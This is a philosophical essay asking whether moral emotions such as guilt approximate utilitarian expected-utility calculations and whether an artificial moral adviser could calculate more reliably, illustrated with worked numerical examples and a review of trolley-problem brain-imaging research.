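# Emotions as substitutes for moral calculation, and whether machines could calculate instead

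## The argument, its terms and a worked example

Moral emotions are the feelings that go with judgments of right and wrong, such as guilt over a broken promise, anger at a cheat, disgust, and sympathy with someone in pain. People often rely on them to decide what to do, but philosophers disagree about how much authority they deserve. One account treats them as shortcuts that quickly give a rough version of the answer a person with unlimited time would reach by working out the consequences of every possible act. If that is right, and a machine could do the calculation itself, the machine might be a better guide to right action than the feelings are.

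Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) come close to stating this argument in full in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. They call emotions "necessary but imperfect proxies" for reasoning and calculation that people lack the mental resources to do, and they describe software that would supply "the real thing". The argument runs as follows, with its premises separated.

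1. The right act is the one with the highest expected utility.
2. People cannot work out expected utilities in the time they have to act.
3. Moral emotions approximate the result of that calculation.
4. A machine could compute the result more closely than the emotions do.
5. So the machine would be a more reliable moral guide than the emotions.

Step 3 is the proxy claim and step 5 the replacement claim. The two are only loosely linked. Step 5 would follow just as well if emotions tracked nothing at all, since a competent machine would then beat them easily. The proxy claim adds the reassurance that if guilt and sympathy do nothing but approximate the sum, nothing is lost when something else calculates it. Giubilini and Savulescu do not quite assert that emotions do nothing else. They note that emotions also draw attention to the morally relevant features of a situation, that approving of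 an act may itself be an emotional attitude, and that emotions move people to act on their judgments. They think software could take over drawing attention, but admit that it cannot take over approving.

Their proposal is also milder than the five steps. The user supplies the moral criteria, and the software gathers the facts and reports which option best meets those criteria. For example, it could tell someone who cares about hens which eggs to buy. A Catholic's advisor would apply Catholic criteria. The argument requires an advisor that goes by expected utility alone, and only a strict utilitarian's advisor would do that.

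### Expected utility and act utilitarianism

The expected utility of an act is a weighted average. One lists the possible outcomes, gives each a number for its value, multiplies that number by the probability of the outcome if one performs the act, and adds up the products:

EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o)

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it scores 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would rank in the same order, but taking the umbrella would score 4 and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The calculation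 therefore requires how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order.

Nothing in the formula so far is moral. Contemporary decision theorists usually take utility to measure a person's preferences, selfish or not. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that any ethical system with complete and transitive preferences over possible histories of the world can assign numbers to those histories. Preferences are complete if they cover every pair of histories, and transitive if preferring a to b and b to c means preferring a to c. An ethics of rules also fits, with a penalty for each breach. But as the umbrella example shows, numbers that record only an ordering do not settle choices under risk.

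The moral content of step 1 comes from act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, counting everyone equally. The classic version attached no probabilities to outcomes, as *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) notes, but expected utility fits into it easily, and step 1 uses this expected version. Step 1 therefore requires adding one person's welfare to another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no clear way to say that 10 for Alice equals 10 for Bob if each person's numbers record only that person's preferences. The encyclopedia's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), still describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, despite problems with infinite values, goods with no common measure, imprecise probabilities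 and aversion to risk.

### Heuristics and emotions

A heuristic is a quick rule that uses little information and is right often enough to be useful. The philosophical paper *No Need to Get Emotional?* describes the mechanism as substitution, in which a person faced with a hard question answers an easier one instead. For example, many people judge how dangerous flying is by how easily they can remember a crash. The paper extends this to emotion. Someone who feels guilty about an act will typically conclude, quickly and without effort, that it was wrong, because noticing the guilt is easier than weighing everything relevant. Psychologists use the term "affect heuristic" for judging an act wrong, or an option risky, by how bad it feels to think about it.

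"Emotion" here is a functional term for an appraisal of a situation together with a push to act, whether or not anyone feels anything. Guilt, for example, appraises one's own conduct as a wrong to somebody and pushes one to make amends, or not to do the thing in the first place. This definition leaves open whether a machine could have feelings. It also fits the experiments reviewed in *No Need to Get Emotional?*, which found that affect sways judgment even when people are not conscious of it.

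That paper's thesis is weaker than step 3. It presents emotions as heuristics for value, without saying that value is expected welfare. It also warns against equating heuristic thinking with one side of a moral dispute, since a utilitarian can rely on quick rules and a believer in strict duties can reason slowly. So evidence that guilt is a heuristic is not yet evidence that it is a heuristic for the utilitarian sum. Wallach (2007), writing about the design of moral machines, raises a different worry, that the capacity to reason may have been built on the emotional system. In that case, feeling and calculating would not be separate methods that one could compare.

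### What kind of machine

An artificial moral agent is a machine that takes moral considerations into account in choosing what to do. The term implies neither consciousness nor responsibility. The philosopher James Moor sorted such machines into kinds that the field still uses. His *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) gives everyday examples. An "ethical impact agent" merely has ethical effects, as a watch does when it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like the cockpit alarm that sounds when a plane flies too low, or the cash machine that checks an account before paying out. An explicit ethical agent identifies ethical information in a variety of situations, works out what to do, and resolves conflicts between principles. The standard example of a full ethical agent is a normal adult human,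 who also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things).

Step 4 concerns explicit agents. A program that flagged every breach of confidence would be an implicit agent, while an explicit one would work out the likely effects of the particular breach. Moor allows that the difference is sometimes only a matter of degree. He also thinks explicit agents don't need consciousness, since a chess program plays well without it by receiving adequate information and processing it well. If the proxy claim is right, guilt is somewhat like a cockpit alarm, because it occurs in roughly the right situations without computing why they are the right ones.

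### Breaking a confidence

Suppose Tom has told his friend Mara, in confidence, that he means to leave the business he runs with his sister. The sister is about to sign a long lease. If Mara tells her, there is a 0.6 chance that she can still get out of it, a benefit to her of 20 units. A quarrel between brother and sister is certain, at a cost of 5. And there is a 0.3 chance that Tom finds out who talked and stops trusting Mara, a loss of 30. All the figures measure changes from what happens if Mara keeps quiet, so silence scores 0. Telling scores

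0.6 × 20 − 5 − 0.3 × 30 = 12 − 5 − 9 = −2.

Mara should stay silent. She would probably have done so without the calculation, because the thought of betraying Tom makes her feel guilty in advance. In this case, guilt leads her to the same choice as the arithmetic, and much faster.

Now suppose Tom is about to move abroad, so the chance of his finding out drops from 0.3 to 0.1. The last term shrinks from 9 to 3, and telling scores +4. The score changes sign at a probability of 7/30, or about 0.23. Mara's guilt may well not shrink, since she is troubled by the betrayal, not the odds of discovery. *No Need to Get Emotional?* offers some general support for this, reporting that an outcome that provokes an intense emotional response weighs heavily in people's thinking regardless of its probability. But that finding concerns emotion in general, with dread of hazards as the main example, and guilt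 might behave differently.

If the sum is right, guilt has led Mara to a choice that is 4 units worse. But many people would say that a betrayal is just as bad when it is unlikely to be discovered, and that Tom has an interest in Mara's keeping her word even if he never learns that she broke it. If that interest is worth more than 4 units, silence is again the better choice. When a feeling conflicts with a calculation, the conflict alone does not show which is wrong. The feeling may not have taken account of a probability, or the calculation may have left out something that the feeling reflected.

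Changing a single value can also change the result, even when no item is missing. If the probability stays at 0.3 but the value of the lost trust falls from 30 to 22, telling scores +0.4, although the outcomes' ranking from best to worst is unchanged. Someone has to supply that value, and Mara has a sense of how hurt Tom would be, partly through empathy. A machine without emotions would have to infer this. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor suggests giving it a stored theory of human needs, with the behavioural signs to watch for.

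Regret is the value lost by acting on an approximation instead of the best possible choice. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) define "moral regret" as the expected loss from using a limited method in place of an ideal reasoner who represents every morally relevant being and follows every interaction. The limits they describe apply to machines as much as to people, because each further person and each further step into the future requires more computation. Their formal model counts only the loss from lumping people together and from stopping the calculation early. Wrong probabilities cause additional loss, which we can calculate using the confidence example.

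Suppose eight in ten of Mara's dilemmas are of the riskier kind, with a 0.3 chance of discovery, and two in ten are of the safer kind, with a 0.1 chance. If guilt always keeps her silent, she loses nothing in the riskier cases and 4 units in each of the safer ones, an average of 0.8 per dilemma. A machine that always classified the dilemmas correctly would lose nothing. A machine that misclassified a third of each kind would lose an average of a third of (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4), or 0.8, the same as guilt, even if all its arithmetic were correct. On these figures, whether a machine does better than guilt depends entirely on how well it can tell the two kinds of dilemma apart.

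### Three meanings of "reliable"

One meaning of "reliable" in step 5, based on regret, is that a guide's verdicts are close to the utilitarian answer. Steps 1 to 4 lead directly to the conclusion only if the word has this meaning.

A second meaning is consistency across like cases. Giubilini and Savulescu call their advisor consistent, meaning that it gives the same output when the moral criteria, the relevant facts and the kind of request are the same. People often fail this test. Giubilini and Savulescu note that outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, despite causing more illness and death. But even a program that always recommended silence would be fully consistent, and it would be wrong in every one of Mara's safer cases.

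Third, a guide may be reliable in the sense that the people affected can accept it making the decision. Moor distinguishes this from competence. A robot might choose a person's next meal well, but she would still be justified in wanting to choose for herself. He thinks it can be better to let a machine decide where humans are too biased or too disorganised, as in the distribution of aid after Hurricane Katrina. Tom might forgive Mara for a decision she had agonised over, but resent the same decision if she had read it off a screen. The first four steps don't address whether people can accept the guide's decisions, so anyone who moves from "closer to the utilitarian answer" to "the guide we should follow" needs another premise.

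The easiest way to test a moral machine is to compare its verdicts with human ones. But if human verdicts come largely from emotions, a high score may show only that the machine has copied this substitute for moral calculation. Moor preferred to assess the machine's justifications, because people disagree so much about the verdicts.

### Which evidence bears on which step

No single kind of evidence bears on all five steps. Step 1 is a claim about what makes acts right, which no experiment alone could establish. Step 4 is the claim that a machine "could" do better, which leaves open whether any machine does. Giubilini and Savulescu conceded in 2017 that in many complex situations human skills were still better than any existing software.

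| Kind of evidence | Steps | What it can help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | 1, 3 | Whether rightness is a matter of expected welfare, and whether emotions aim at it |
| Experiments on the general population | 3 | Whether feelings drive moral verdicts, and whether they respond to numbers and probabilities |
| Studies of people with reduced emotion | 3 | Whether judgment gets closer to the utilitarian answer, or further from it, when feeling is weak |
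| Complexity analysis | 2, 4 | How much computing the calculation takes, for people and for machines |
| Decision theory | 1, 4 | Whether anyone can supply the probabilities and values |
| Game theory and trust experiments | 3, 5 | Whether emotions do useful work that case-by-case calculation would undo |
| Robots and programs built to calculate | 4 | How well explicit calculation performs in practice |
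| Language models | 4, 5 | Whether machines that learned from human text calculate, or reproduce human reactions |

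## Philosophical arguments for and against the proxy claim

Few would dispute step 2 of the argument, that people cannot do the calculation in time. The proxy claim needs its own argument, because a quick response can be useful without approximating anything.

### Why a limited mind needs shortcuts

Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and psychology, argued that any mind with limited capacity would need emotion. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) treated the central nervous system as a serial processor, which does only a few things at a time. He estimated that it can handle about seven familiar items, such as digits or short words, in a tenth of a second, and needs about 30 seconds to memorise a pair of nonsense syllables. Such a system can serve several goals by queuing them and dropping each one once the result is good enough. But some needs are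 urgent, so the system also needs a process that monitors for urgent conditions and can interrupt whatever else is going on.

Simon identified this interruption with much of what people call emotion. Sudden noises, hunger and anxious memories set it off. He thought other people set it off especially often because they are the most active and least predictable part of anyone's surroundings. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) later listed his theory among those that trace emotions to interruptions and to conflicts between goals.

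Suppose Mara is chatting with Tom's sister and is about to mention his plans when a pang of guilt stops her. Simon's theory explains why she stops but not why she should then keep quiet, because an interrupt only redirects attention and need not include any estimate of how good or bad the options are. Simon was not writing about moral judgment, and his theory supports only step 2. It also applies to any serial processor with several goals and some deadlines, so such a machine would need an interrupt too.

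The philosopher R. M. Hare linked the proxy claim to utilitarianism by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. According to *Richard Hare*, a profile on a website about utilitarianism, he introduced the idea in a book of 1963 and developed it fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). Hare illustrated the levels with two extreme characters, the "archangel" and the "prole". The archangel has "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge, and no human weaknesses", as quoted on *Philosophers*, an Oxford web page about Hare, and applies the act-utilitarian principle directly to each case. The prole cannot do this and relies on intuitions and trained feelings. Real people are a mixture of the two. Hare thought that they should use the archangel's method, as far as they can, to decide which feelings to cultivate, and then mostly act on those feelings. A reviewer in the London Review of Books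 noted his impatience with philosophers who stop at the lower, intuitive level, whom he called "intuitionists".

In his lecture in the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Hare describes a father who ought to take his children for a picnic and also ought to show a friend round the colleges. He cannot do both, and Hare asks why people are still so certain that both are duties. On the two-level theory, each duty is a general principle with a trained feeling attached, and critical thinking has to choose between them. If the father rightly chooses his friend, he will still feel bad about the children. A utilitarian can be glad that he does, since a man who felt nothing would probably let his children down more often.

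This reason for trusting feelings differs from the one in step 3. A feeling can be worth having even if it often gives the wrong answer, as long as the person would do worse without it. On the earlier figures, Mara loses an average of 0.8 units per dilemma by following her guilt, because it keeps her silent in the safer cases. Suppose she calculates instead, but she enjoys passing on news and tends to persuade herself that a risky case is safe. If she does this in half of the risky cases, she loses 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8, the same as before, even if she judges every safer case correctly. If she does it more often, she should keep her guilt. This is not an objection to a machine that really resembles the archangel, but a machine with poor information or a bias of its own would be in Mara's position.

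### Tracking wrongness without computing it

One objection to the proxy claim is that people who feel guilty are not thinking about total welfare. Sinnott-Armstrong, Young and Cushman helped to answer it in 2010 by proposing that people judge acts by the affect heuristic. *Moral Intuitions and an Affect Heuristic*, a set of lecture notes, explains the idea by distinguishing between tracking something and computing it. A motion detector tracks the presence of people by computing a pattern of infrared energy. People track whether food is toxic by how its smell or taste makes them feel. Similarly, guilt might track the utilitarian answer even though people who feel it are not adding up welfare.

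The distinction leaves open what guilt tracks. If a motion detector goes off whenever a large dog walks past, its owner can look outside and learn that it tracks warm, moving bodies. But there is no agreed way to check whether an act is wrong, so an account of the mechanism, however good, cannot establish step 3 by itself.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described several moral heuristics and the errors they lead to. In *No Need to Get Emotional?*, the philosopher Szigeti reports two that involve emotion. With the "outrage heuristic", people set a punishment by how outrageous the offence seems. With the "revulsion heuristic", they judge sexual conduct by how disgusting they find it. *The heuristics theory of emotions and moderate rationalism* (2022), which develops the same approach as Szigeti's paper, contrasts outrage with the harm the offender did or intended. Utilitarians would add that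 a punishment is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Outrage is therefore a good proxy for the right penalty only if severe punishment does the most good when the act is most outrageous.

Revulsion is harder to interpret. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about a brother and sister who have sex as consenting adults, with no possibility of pregnancy. Most condemned it at once. *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?* (Allman and Woodward, 2008) reports that when Haidt asked for reasons, people mentioned harms such as birth defects. When reminded that the story ruled these out, they said that it just seemed wrong. Perhaps revulsion is a proxy for harm and misfires when there is none. Or perhaps it never had much to do with harm, and people cite harm because it is a respectable reason. Haidt's case fits both explanations, but the proxy claim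 requires the first.

Szigeti thinks that emotional heuristics fail in predictable ways. Guilt is strongest when one person does a single visible thing that quickly hurts one or a few others. It weakens when many people contribute, when the harm builds up slowly or far away, or when it is spread thinly over many victims. Suppose 10,000 people each pollute a little, and each person's pollution lowers the welfare of each of 10,000 others by 0.001 units. Each polluter then does 10 units of harm, as much as someone who causes one serious injury worth 10, but will probably feel far less guilty. Szigeti points out that consequentialists and their opponents both think contributing to such harms is often blameworthy.

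Guilt can also occur where it seems out of place. In the story of Sophie's Choice, a mother must choose which of her two children will die, or lose both. She is likely to feel something like guilt, even though her choice saved a child. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own is likely to feel it too. Sunstein regarded exotic cases like Sophie's as largely irrelevant to ethics. Szigeti disagrees, because the feeling and the considered judgment coincide in ordinary cases, and only unusual ones show that they differ. This disagreement matters for step 3 because excluding unusual cases makes the proxy claim easier to believe but also harder to test.

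Szigeti also allows that an emotion may work indirectly, by prompting someone to use another shortcut. Fear, for instance, may bring past disasters to mind and so make another one seem likely. An emotion that worked only in this way would produce no moral judgment to compare with the utilitarian one.

### Feelings as evidence

*The heuristics theory of emotions and moderate rationalism* distinguishes the property that an emotion picks out from the property that matters. Fear picks out what is fearsome, and a large hairy spider is fearsome even if it is harmless. We can find out whether it is dangerous by reasoning or by asking an expert. Most fearsome things are dangerous, so fear is evidence of danger, though further evidence can outweigh it. Likewise, guilt picks out acts that merit guilt, which are often but not always wrong.

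On this theory, a feeling still counts as evidence after the person has thought the matter through. The philosopher Michael Brady objects that this is double-counting, because the feeling rests on the same reasons as the judgment. If a bull is charging, its sharp horns and speed are reasons both to judge it dangerous and to fear it. The 2022 paper replies that fear and judgment respond to different properties, fearsomeness and dangerousness, so adding fear to judgment is like adding a witness's report to what one has seen.

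That reply is too quick, because two different results can carry the same information. A thermometer marked in both Celsius and Fahrenheit shows two different numbers, but anyone who has read the first learns nothing from the second. A witness is useful because they may have noticed something new. Likewise, a feeling adds evidence when it responds to something the reasoning left out.

Allman and Woodward think that moral intuitions, which they believe usually involve emotion, can work like an experienced nurse's intuitions about a patient. In their example, a novice nurse on a ward for newborn babies noticed that a premature baby was lethargic and that her temperature had dropped, though it was still within the normal range, and thought the baby was stable. A more experienced nurse felt that the baby "looked funny", with mottled skin and a rounded belly, and told the doctor that the baby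 was in serious trouble. The baby had the beginnings of sepsis, which would probably have killed her without immediate treatment. The experienced nurse had learned from many earlier cases to combine signs that she might not have been able to list. Allman and Woodward also say that American officials who approved degrading interrogations in Iraq failed to appreciate how humiliating they were, and suggest that more emotional engagement might have made this clear.

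They then consider whether one could identify what an intuition responds to, assess that directly, and do without the intuition. They answer that people who deliberate consciously about complex problems tend to concentrate on a few aspects and neglect the rest. This is a good reason for a person to keep her feelings, but a weaker reason against using a machine, which might consider thousands of factors at once. The replacement claim then depends on whether those factors include the ones the feeling was responding to. If they do, Brady is right and the feeling adds nothing. But if, for example, the machine has no data on humiliation, ignoring people's disgust at an interrogation discards the only evidence that someone was humiliated.

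### How feelings might come to approximate a sum

None of the theories so far explains how a feeling could match the result of a calculation that nobody has done. In *Emotions in Artificial Intelligence*, Borotschnig (2025) suggests a mechanism, which he calls speculative, in which emotions are "compressed summaries of prior evaluations" combined with signals of current need. The mind stores each past episode with an emotional label. When a new situation resembles an old one, the mind retrieves the old label and applies it, which makes some actions more attractive. In his outline for a machine, slower planning starts only if there is time and the stakes are high. After acting, the system compares the outcome with the predicted one and revises the labels.

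If Mara once revealed a secret and lost a friend, the memory might make her uneasy about revealing Tom's. Her unease would contain some information about the likelihood of a bad outcome, since it would be stronger if most of her past indiscretions had ended badly. This link to past experience would also explain why her guilt might not diminish when Tom moves abroad and is less likely to find out. The new situation still resembles the old ones in most respects, and the feeling does not separately account for the chance of discovery.

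But the label summarises how things turned out for Mara, as far as she could tell, while act utilitarianism also counts what happened to everybody else. Sympathy would bring in some of this when she saw that others were hurt, but she may never learn how her silence harmed Tom's sister. The experienced nurse had an advantage because medical tests later showed whether her guesses had been right. Mara rarely gets such results, so she might keep a bad habit for years without any sign that it was bad. Borotschnig's mechanism could produce feelings that approximate expected welfare, but only in someone who regularly found out how her choices affected others and cared about it.

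Borotschnig argues that artificial agents also have limited time, limited computing power and incomplete information, and might benefit from emotion-like shortcuts for the same reasons animals do. If he is right, a moral machine might rely on proxies too, and the comparison in step 5 would be between two sets of shortcuts.

### The case for an artificial adviser

Giubilini and Savulescu begin their case for an artificial moral adviser with human failings. People handle information badly, for example when fear of an outcome makes it seem more likely than it is. They also apply their own principles inconsistently, as when racist intuitions distort the judgments of people committed to equality. Neither criticism depends on utilitarianism, since the standard is the facts in the first case and the person's own values in the second.

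Giubilini and Savulescu model the adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can keep them all in mind at once, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. The software would approach this ideal in most respects, but it would apply its user's values. If she could not state them, it would ask her questions and infer them from her answers. It might then give unwelcome advice, such as telling a utilitarian user to donate half of her income. They think she might respond by giving a third, or by deciding that utilitarianism is too demanding. Philosophers call this mutual adjustment of principles and particular judgments "reflective equilibrium". Her feelings remain part of the process, because they probably make the advice seem excessive.

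Giubilini and Savulescu distrust emotions partly because they think people cannot know when emotions are trustworthy. Szigeti and the 2022 paper hold that emotions fail in systematic ways. If so, people could rely on guilt among friends and neighbours and use calculation for pollution or epidemics, and there would be less reason to replace guilt altogether. Szigeti's view is convincing for harms to which thousands contribute, since anyone can see that these differ from a quarrel between two people. It helps less with Mara, because her safer and riskier dilemmas may feel exactly alike.

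An adviser that applies its user's principles is also only as good as those principles. The 2022 paper cites Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim for escaping slavery but cannot bring himself to do it. Huck's feelings led him to do the right thing against his considered judgment. A consistent and well-informed adviser applying his professed principles would have told him to betray Jim. Giubilini and Savulescu propose basic moral filters, perhaps chosen by a panel of experts, to block the worst advice. But a panel drawn from Huck's town would probably have agreed with his principles.

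### Feelings selected for reproductive success

Natural selection favours traits that help their bearers leave descendants. If it shaped guilt, anger and sympathy, we would expect these feelings to serve the person who has them, along with relatives and partners, in the conditions of early human life. Act utilitarianism counts everyone equally, so even if the feelings are good approximations, they may approximate the wrong quantity. Evolution helps explain why people would have emotional heuristics, and Szigeti and Borotschnig both appeal to it for this purpose. But the benefits they describe are survival, reproduction and cooperation, which differ from the welfare of everyone.

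Feelings that give people the wrong weights can still lead to the right verdict in many cases. Suppose an act costs a woman's child 2 units of welfare and gives ten strangers 1 unit each. If everyone's welfare counts equally, the total is 10 − 2 = 8, so the act is right. If her feelings give each stranger a tenth of the weight of her child, the total is 10 × 0.1 − 2 = −1, and the act feels wrong. If the act cost her child only 0.5 units, the two totals would be 9.5 and 0.5, and the act would feel right despite her bias. Such feelings go wrong mainly when a small loss to someone close is set against larger total gains to people further away.

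One reply is that a good proxy need not have evolved as one. Trees did not evolve rings to record rainfall, but scientists can use the rings to learn about past rainfall. The proxy claim requires only that feelings correlate with expected welfare, whatever their origin. This is correct, but if selection favoured something other than general welfare, evolution no longer gives a reason to believe the claim. The correlation then needs separate evidence, most of all for the welfare of strangers, animals and people not yet born.

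A better reply, drawing on Allman and Woodward, is that learning might correct the evolved weights, at least where people get to see whom they have helped or hurt. They do see this in most dealings between friends, like Mara's, but not when they do small harms to people on another continent. Allman and Woodward argue that the emotional processes behind intuition are not primitive, because the brain areas involved have changed a great deal since humans separated from other primates, and that people learn from experience what to feel. They would take Senator John McCain's intuitions about torture more seriously than Vice President Dick Cheney's, because McCain had personal experience of it.

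The evolutionary objection limits the proxy claim to familiar, small-scale situations and does not refute it there. It mostly supports the replacement claim, since a designer can make a machine give everyone equal weight. But the machine also needs values, such as how much Tom's lost trust matters. If it learned that value by asking Mara, who is fond of him, her partiality would be built into the figure of 30, and equal weighting afterwards would not remove it.

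### If values depend on emotions

Many philosophers, following David Hume, hold that values depend on emotions. If an act is wrong because people respond to it with guilt or indignation, there seems to be no independent moral fact for guilt to approximate. These emotions would determine what is wrong, as votes determine the result of an election.

But one person's vote can be a good or bad guide to an election result, even though the result consists only of votes. Similarly, Mara's guilt could approximate a total made up largely of other people's feelings. Utilitarians already let value depend on feelings, since they include Tom's hurt and his sister's relief in the sum. They deny only that Mara's guilt decides how much those feelings count.

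Szigeti argues against a more specific view, that emotions are the highest court of appeal about value. Its defenders accept that emotions are sometimes mistaken, but think that only emotions can ultimately settle a dispute about whether something is shameful or courageous. Szigeti first points to emotions that persist against better judgment, like the fear of someone who knows that she cannot fall. She has to rely on reflection to dismiss that fear as inappropriate. And Sophie may be unable to tell whether she feels guilt or regret, so her feeling can hardly settle whether she did wrong.

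Defenders might restrict the view to normal people in normal conditions. Szigeti answers that a straight stick in water looks bent to everyone with normal eyesight. He also cites Bartels and Pizarro (2011), who found that people with more callous and psychopathic traits were more likely to endorse utilitarian solutions to moral dilemmas. If normal emotions were the final authority, this finding would count as evidence against utilitarianism. Szigeti thinks utilitarianism may well be false, but that this would be a bad way to show it.

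The comparison with the stick works only if values, like sticks, have properties that don't depend on how people respond to them. Szigeti admits in a note that someone could avoid his argument by rejecting that assumption, although the philosophers he criticises do not want to. His argument therefore does not answer one version of the original objection, in which what is valuable is whatever people would approve of if they were calm and fully informed.

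Even then, a version of the proxy claim survives, because Mara's guilt might approximate what she would feel if she knew everything relevant. Her guilt would approximate the sum of expected welfare only if informed people would approve of maximising that sum. A machine could still help by supplying the information, or by predicting how people would feel if they had it. Those predictions would require a great deal of evidence about human emotions, and as Giubilini and Savulescu concede, people would still have to do the approving. The objection defeats both claims outright only if what someone feels at the moment defines whether an act is right or wrong. In that case nobody could be mistaken about right and wrong, but even the philosophers Szigeti criticises allow for mistakes.

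### If the right act need not have the highest expected utility

Step 1 is disputed. In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man into its path, which will kill him. Most people judge that pushing him is wrong, although four fewer people would die. A utilitarian may conclude that their feelings are mistaken, while someone who thinks the man has a right not to be used this way will conclude that the calculation is mistaken. According to the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, such judgments come from automatic emotional responses, but a judgment can have an emotional cause and still be true.

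Utilitarians can reply, as Hare does, that people acquire their intuitions from ordinary life, where killing an innocent person almost never does good. Allman and Woodward make a related point about an example by Bernard Williams, in which a captain is about to kill twenty villagers and offers to release nineteen if Jim, an explorer, kills one. Philosophers usually stipulate that the captain will do as he says, but in reality Jim would have to wonder whether he would.

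Suppose that if Jim kills one person, the captain keeps his promise with probability p, and otherwise all twenty die. The expected number of deaths is 20 − 19p. If Jim refuses, the captain carries out his threat with probability q, and the expected number is 20q. With p and q both at 0.5, killing leads to 10.5 expected deaths and refusing to 10. Jim's reluctance would then be consistent with the calculation, even before counting the chance that the captain draws him into further crimes.

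If it were certain that killing would lead to one death and refusing to twenty, many people would still be reluctant to kill. A utilitarian can say that their feelings have not adjusted to such an artificial situation. Allman and Woodward doubt that people can adjust their intuitions at will, so they think we can learn little from intuitions about such cases. But if so, the cases also cannot show that the reluctance is about consequences. Allman and Woodward are not committed to utilitarianism, and suggest that emotional processing may enable people to take account of intentions, dignity and respect. Jim's reluctance might be a response to the wrong of killing someone or to the bad results that killing usually has, and the example does not show which.

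If step 1 is false, both claims fail as stated. A match between feelings and expected welfare would have no special moral importance, and even a machine that calculated expected welfare perfectly would be using the wrong moral standard. One can restate the claims with a different standard, but their plausibility then depends on which standard is chosen.

Suppose that welfare matters but that betraying a confidence is also bad in itself, by 5 units. Telling then scores 4 − 5 = −1 in Mara's safer cases and −2 − 5 = −7 in the riskier ones. Silence is always right, so her guilt, which used to lose 0.8 units per dilemma, now loses nothing. A machine that calculated welfare alone, without error, would tell in every safer case and lose an average of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 units per dilemma. A machine that included the penalty would do as well as guilt, and could do better in cases where so much is at stake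 that the confidence should be broken. The proxy claim still holds, and the replacement claim holds if the designers choose the right penalty.

If breaking a confidence is always wrong, Mara's guilt is again right every time, but it is no longer a substitute for a difficult calculation. She only has to recognise that Tom told her something in confidence, which she can do without a machine. The difficulty returns when two duties conflict, as they do for the father with the picnic and the visiting friend. A theory of absolute duties must then rank them, and a machine could help only if someone had given it the ranking.

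Sometimes the right response includes a feeling. A friend in mourning may need someone to share her grief as well as someone to organise the funeral. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that their adviser could recommend compassion and even encourage it, but the user would have to feel it. Szigeti accepts that people sometimes ought to have a particular emotion, and thinks this is compatible with emotions being heuristics.

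## Experiments on feeling and moral judgment in the general population

The proxy claim has two testable consequences. If feelings stand in for a calculation, they should influence moral verdicts, and if they approximate its result, they should respond to how much welfare is at stake. Researchers have studied how feelings influence verdicts mainly with trolley cases, and how feelings respond to numbers mainly with charity appeals.

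### Brain scans and the trolley cases

In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people approve of diverting it, but most reject pushing the man in the footbridge case, although that would also kill one person to save five. *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene and colleagues, 2001) proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a stronger emotional response than the thought of hitting a switch, and that this explains the different verdicts.

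The researchers ran two experiments, each with nine undergraduates. Each participant lay in a brain scanner, read 60 dilemmas and judged a proposed act "appropriate" or "inappropriate". The researchers classed a moral dilemma as "personal" if the act would probably cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group and the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat. One example was throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. They classed other moral dilemmas as "impersonal", such as whether to keep the money in a lost wallet. Some dilemmas had no moral content, such as whether to take a bus or a train.

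During personal dilemmas, participants showed more activity in three brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. In the second experiment, participants also took longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject it. Greene and colleagues inferred that people who approved had to overcome an emotional response first.

The timing result was an artefact. McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the result came from several dilemmas in which the harm had no good utilitarian justification, so nearly everyone quickly rejected it. In dilemmas with a real conflict, approving the harm took no longer than rejecting it. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, accepted the correction but argued that later studies still supported his theory.

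Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out a different weakness in the scans. The scans showed that brain activity during personal dilemmas differed from activity during other dilemmas, but they didn't compare people who approved with people who refused. The emotion might have been present without affecting the verdict.

In *Any Animal Whatever*, the legal scholar John Mikhail observes that 22 of the 25 personal scenarios describe battery or intentional homicide, and that the other three also describe crimes or civil wrongs. He thinks people know moral rules unconsciously, much as they know the grammar of their language. In his view, they unconsciously work out who did what to whom, and for what purpose, and judge the act wrong if it was a battery. An emotion may accompany the judgment, but this computation produces the judgment. The brain scans would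 look the same if people were upset by these acts because they had already judged them wrong.

If Mikhail is right, people reach moral verdicts by applying rules, such as a ban on battery, and guilt is not a shortcut to those verdicts. Applying such rules differs from computing the utilitarian sum, though the rules might still approximate expected welfare. In that case the rules would be the proxy, and the feelings would only signal a verdict already reached.

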